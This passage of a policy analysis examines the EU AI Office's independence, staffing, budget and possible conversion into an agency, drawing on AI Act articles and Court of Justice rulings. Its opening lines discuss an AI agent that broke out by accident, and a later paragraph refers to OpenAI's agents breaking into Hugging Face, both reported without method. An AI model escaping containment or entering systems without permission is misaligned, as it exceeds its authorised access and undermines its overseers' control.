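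The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an agent that breaks out by accident does not fit that definition well. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale in the EU at the time, because the provider would then have had a continuing duty to assess and reduce the model's risks.

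## The dispute over the Office's independence from 2024 to 2026

The Commission will decide whether to open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. It also negotiates trade with the United States and wants European industry to use more AI, so it's reasonable to ask whether the people who police AI models should work for it. But many of the complaints about the Office since 2024 are about slow hiring, tight budgets or secrecy, which turning the Office into an agency wouldn't necessarily fix.

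### The complaints of 2024

The first argument over the Office's autonomy took place inside the Commission. Euractiv reported on a draft of the founding decision on 23 January 2024, the day before the decision was adopted. According to a summary of the report by LUMSA, an Italian university, it was still a delicate question whether the Office would become an entity with its own political objectives or remain an extension of the unit responsible for the AI Act. Another summary, published anonymously as hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI*, adds that the Commission amended the draft after an internal consultation to protect other departments' powers. The final text contains a clause protecting those powers. Some Commission departments seem to have feared an Office with too much independence.

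In a meeting with the Commission a week later, Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the member states that asked how it would redistribute the Digital Europe Programme's funds and whether the Office would have enough staff, according to Kroet in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. The Commission replied that it had not counted on extra financing in the EU's 2021–2027 budget plan. It intended to recruit 80 people from elsewhere and transfer 20 of its own staff.

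The choice of a director raised questions of both independence and transparency. In March, the Commission said that it would start looking for one only after the Act's final approval and would follow its ordinary procedures for management posts (Kroet, 2024, *Commission to look for head of AI Office*). On 11 April, a Green, a liberal and a Christian Democrat member of the European Parliament asked the Commission in a joint written question how it would choose the director, how it would attract international experts and whether candidates would attend public hearings in Parliament (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*). They wanted someone able to "stand strong in the face of unprecedented lobbying efforts".

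The remark about lobbying and the request for hearings concern independence. Such a hearing is normal for the head of an agency but would be unusual for a director inside a Commission department. ENISA's chosen candidate for executive director, for example, answers MEPs' questions before the appointment.

By mid-May the post was still vacant. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* reported that the Office had 64 deliverables and too few people, and that three MEPs were unhappy with the transparency and pace of recruitment. On 23 May, Kroet (2024) wrote in *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* that the reorganisation still needed the commissioners' approval. Sioli, a rumoured candidate along with Tudorache, said that the Commission had received more than 500 applications for jobs at the Office. On 29 May the Commission announced the new structure,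 with Sioli in charge.

That filled the vacancy but did not answer the complaint about openness. In *EU AI Office*, the civil-society group CAIDP Europe welcomed the Office but regretted the "opacity" around its creation.

The search for a lead scientific adviser took much longer. The adviser influences how the Commission judges whether models comply with the Act, so political interference in the appointment would matter. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*, reported in October that the search had been "caught in internal political dynamics" and that the Commission was admitting outside candidates because it had found nobody suitable within the EU institutions. "Internal political dynamics" could mean interference or just an ordinary turf fight. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that the post was still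 empty in May 2025 despite "dozens of applications". Abate was appointed in the summer of 2026, about a year after model providers' duties began to apply.

### Promotion and enforcement in one directorate

Article 2 of the European Commission's 2024 decision gives the Office two jobs that can conflict. The Office must implement and enforce the AI Act (paragraph 1) and also support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI that contributes to the EU's competitiveness and growth (paragraph 2).

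The Office presents itself in the same way. A July job notice from the European Commission (2026) describes a team responsible both for implementing the Act and for fostering trustworthy AI development. In 2025, *The European AI Office*, a page on the EU's open data portal (data.europa.eu), described the Office's mission as supporting "those building Europe's AI future". Only about half of the staff work in the two main enforcement units, regulation and safety. Just before August 2026, the Cypriot news outlet Politis reported in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* that these units had 71 people in total, out of more than 140 in the whole Office.

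The Digital Omnibus added another overlap in the Office's roles. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Office run an EU-level regulatory sandbox for the AI systems it supervises, with priority access for smaller companies. The Office could therefore help a firm develop a product and later investigate it. National authorities that run sandboxes have the same double role.

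The Commission answers that the two jobs support each other. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Virkkunen argued in autumn 2026 that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. That may well be true of rules in general, but it helps less in particular cases. If the safety unit wanted to restrict a model that European companies had just built into their products, for instance, the objection would reach a director who is also responsible for getting those companies to use AI.

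### Political and trade pressure

There is little public evidence that anyone has pressured the Office itself. In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, to advise it on speeding up industrial use of AI. Benifei and 40 other MEPs asked about his selection, his declaration of interests and safeguards against undue influence, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). Snabe advises the Commission and has no role in enforcement.

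The other evidence concerns policy in general. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, states that American lobbying for deregulation has influenced the EU's priorities in implementing the Act. Uuk summarises a New York Times report from September 2026 which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed implementation. The report also said that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical risks. None of these accounts describes a commissioner telling the Office to drop a case, but the Office has had its main powers for only four months, and such an instruction would probably not become public quickly.

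Competition law provides a better-documented example of trade policy affecting an enforcement decision. In September 2025, news agencies reported that the Commission had held back a fine on Google's advertising business after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns. The EU was then trying to settle a tariff dispute with the United States. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so trade concerns seem to have delayed it but not prevented it.

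An agency could face foreign pressure too. In December 2025 the US government imposed a visa ban on Breton, who had left office by then, over his role in the Digital Services Act. It could do the same to an agency's director.

### Who has a legal duty to be independent

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but the Act contains no such sentence about the AI Office. In Article 70, the Omnibus changed only the paragraph on guidance and advice.

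The new Articles 75a and 75d list the provisions of the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, that apply to the Office. They leave out the provision that requires market surveillance authorities to act independently. There is an argument that this duty still reaches the Office indirectly, because the Omnibus's preamble says the Office has the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority for the AI systems it supervises. But a preamble can only help to interpret a duty, not create one. The argument also wouldn't cover AI models, which the Commission supervises under other articles.

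Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be "completely independent" and forbids its members to take instructions from any government or other body. The EU's staff rules similarly forbid officials to take instructions from anyone outside their institution. These rules protect the Office against instructions from the French or US government, for example, but not from the commissioner's own staff, because the Office is part of the Commission.

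Defenders of the arrangement can also point to the Commission's record of enforcing competition law against large companies for decades. It opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act within months of the main duties starting to apply to large platforms, as Christoph (2026) recalls in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It then opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year. The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after that case began. Christoph adds that the team behind those cases had more staff than the AI Office and had experience from competition law.

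Formal independence doesn't guarantee vigorous enforcement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies under EU data protection law, is independent by statute. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless cites it as an authority that interpreted the law idiosyncratically and that other European authorities had to correct through binding decisions. Christoph makes the related argument that central enforcement avoids the delays and inconsistencies of 27 national systems.

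Court review protects a company that the Commission fines, but does little about a case the Commission never opens. Novelli and colleagues also worry that outsiders can't easily see the Office's advice to the Commission, which makes the resulting decisions harder to challenge. EU law lets institutions withhold documents to protect commercial interests, and Novelli and colleagues recommend interpreting that exception narrowly for the Office. Agency status alone wouldn't solve the transparency problem, since their example of such problems is Frontex, the EU's border agency.

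The Omnibus now requires the Office to publish its decisions on AI systems, including the company's name and any penalty. This requirement does not cover suspicions that the Office never follows up, because they lead to no decision.

### Whether an agency could do the job

Novelli and colleagues make the most developed case for an agency. They suggest turning the Office into a decentralised body with its own legal identity, like the European Food Safety Authority or the European Medicines Agency. The new body would be freer from the Commission's political agenda and could issue binding decisions.

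They are fairly cautious about an independent agency. It could become isolated from the other institutions, or cut its workload by declaring that only "pure AI" falls within its remit. It could also drift away from the Commission's policy, though research on existing agencies suggests that they stay close to their "parent" departments. If a new agency did the same, independence would be less dangerous than critics fear, but it would also give the agency less freedom than supporters hope. Earlier in the article, the authors prefer a hybrid in which a Commission department and one or more agencies share the work.

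A 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice creates a legal difficulty. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies under Belgian private law run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the payments they demanded. The Court ruled that an institution can delegate only powers it has itself, and that these must be clearly defined executive powers open to strict review. An institution can't delegate wide discretion, because that would shift responsibility to a body the treaty had not made responsible.

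The Court loosened this rule in January 2014. Britain had challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The Court upheld the power, noting that ESMA, unlike the bodies in Meroni, was a public body created by the EU legislature. The law also set precise conditions for using the power. ESMA could act only if there was a threat to financial markets or stability with cross-border implications, and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately.

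An agency can therefore take binding decisions that call for expert judgement if the law limits that judgement closely enough. However, the Court still relied on the Meroni rule in June 2024, in a case about a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It held that the rescue plan drawn up by an EU agency had binding effect only because the Commission had endorsed it.

An AI agency could probably demand documents and impose fines under detailed criteria. Its authority would be more open to challenge if it decided whether a developer has done enough about a "systemic risk", or whether a model should leave the EU market altogether. Parliament and the Council could write stricter conditions for those decisions, or let the agency investigate and the Commission decide. Under a similar arrangement, the EMA assesses new medicines and the Commission authorises them. EFSA also mainly gives scientific advice,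 so neither is a very good model for the agency with binding powers that Novelli and colleagues describe.

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority is a closer comparison. Parliament and the Council created it in 2024, within weeks of adopting the AI Act, so they were evidently willing to give an agency strong powers. It has legal personality and a duty of independence, and from 2028 it will directly supervise about 40 financial firms, with the power to fine them. We don't yet know how well it will use these powers, but ESMA has supervised credit rating agencies since 2011 and has fined several, including Fitch and Moody's.

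This option could take years to put in place. The Commission proposed the anti-money-laundering authority in 2021, seven years before the authority is due to begin direct supervision. A similar delay for AI would be serious unless the existing Office kept its powers in the meantime.

### Staff and money

In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office still had no head of its safety unit. The Office advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, far below what leading AI companies pay, and could hire only EU citizens. Applicants took other jobs while they waited for an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable law to enforce, had around 250 people. An EU agency would normally have the same pay scales and a similar nationality rule, so independence would do little to help recruitment, but it would give the Office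 a budget that DG CNECT couldn't reassign.

When the Commission's enforcement powers were about to start, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, drew attention to the size of the unit that evaluates models. The published figures cover different groups of people:

| Date | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 100 planned | Kroet |
| May 2024 | 140, according to Breton | European Commission |
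| Mid-2025 | More than 100 experts | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit | Agence Europe |
| July 2026 | 36 in the unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| July 2026 | 71 in the regulation and safety units together | Politis |

Breton's figure of 140 probably included unfilled posts, since later counts are lower. The figures of 36 and "over 40" are most likely for the same unit, perhaps with vacancies or temporary staff counted differently.

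Politis reported that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts to the two units in 2027, which would bring their total to roughly 110. In December 2024, Voss had called for at least 200 in those units. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Novelli and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the Act required adequate resources for national authorities but not for the Office. The Omnibus filled that gap with Article 64(3). Under the preamble, the Commission should also provide enough "permanent personnel" with technical expertise, but the posts it advertised that summer were for contract staff. Another new provision lets the Office reclaim supervision costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules, but this money would arrive only after an infringement and couldn't pay for a standing team.

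Voss returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Uuk's newsletter of 6 October, he told a POLITICO podcast that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such fast developments and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, so this wasn't routine opposition criticism. He was complaining about speed and capacity, not independence. The Commission had sent its first requests for information in August, which partly answers his complaint, but such requests are an early step.

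That November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain took a similar position in an open letter to EU leaders. Joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, they asked for full enforcement and more capacity to check developers' claims. The letter's main demands, as listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), do not include changing the Office's legal status.

### The reviews due in 2028 and 2029

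Article 112 of the Act, which the Omnibus left unchanged, requires the Commission to evaluate the Office by 2 August 2028. The Commission must examine whether the Office has enough powers, and whether proper enforcement requires an "upgrade" and more resources. The article doesn't define "upgrade", which could mean anything from a larger directorate to a separate body.

A second review, due by 2 August 2029, must assess how enforcement is structured and whether the EU needs an agency to resolve any shortcomings. The Commission will write both reports and send them to Parliament and the Council. If Parliament and the Council wanted an agency, the Commission would normally have to propose the law that took the Office out of its own control.
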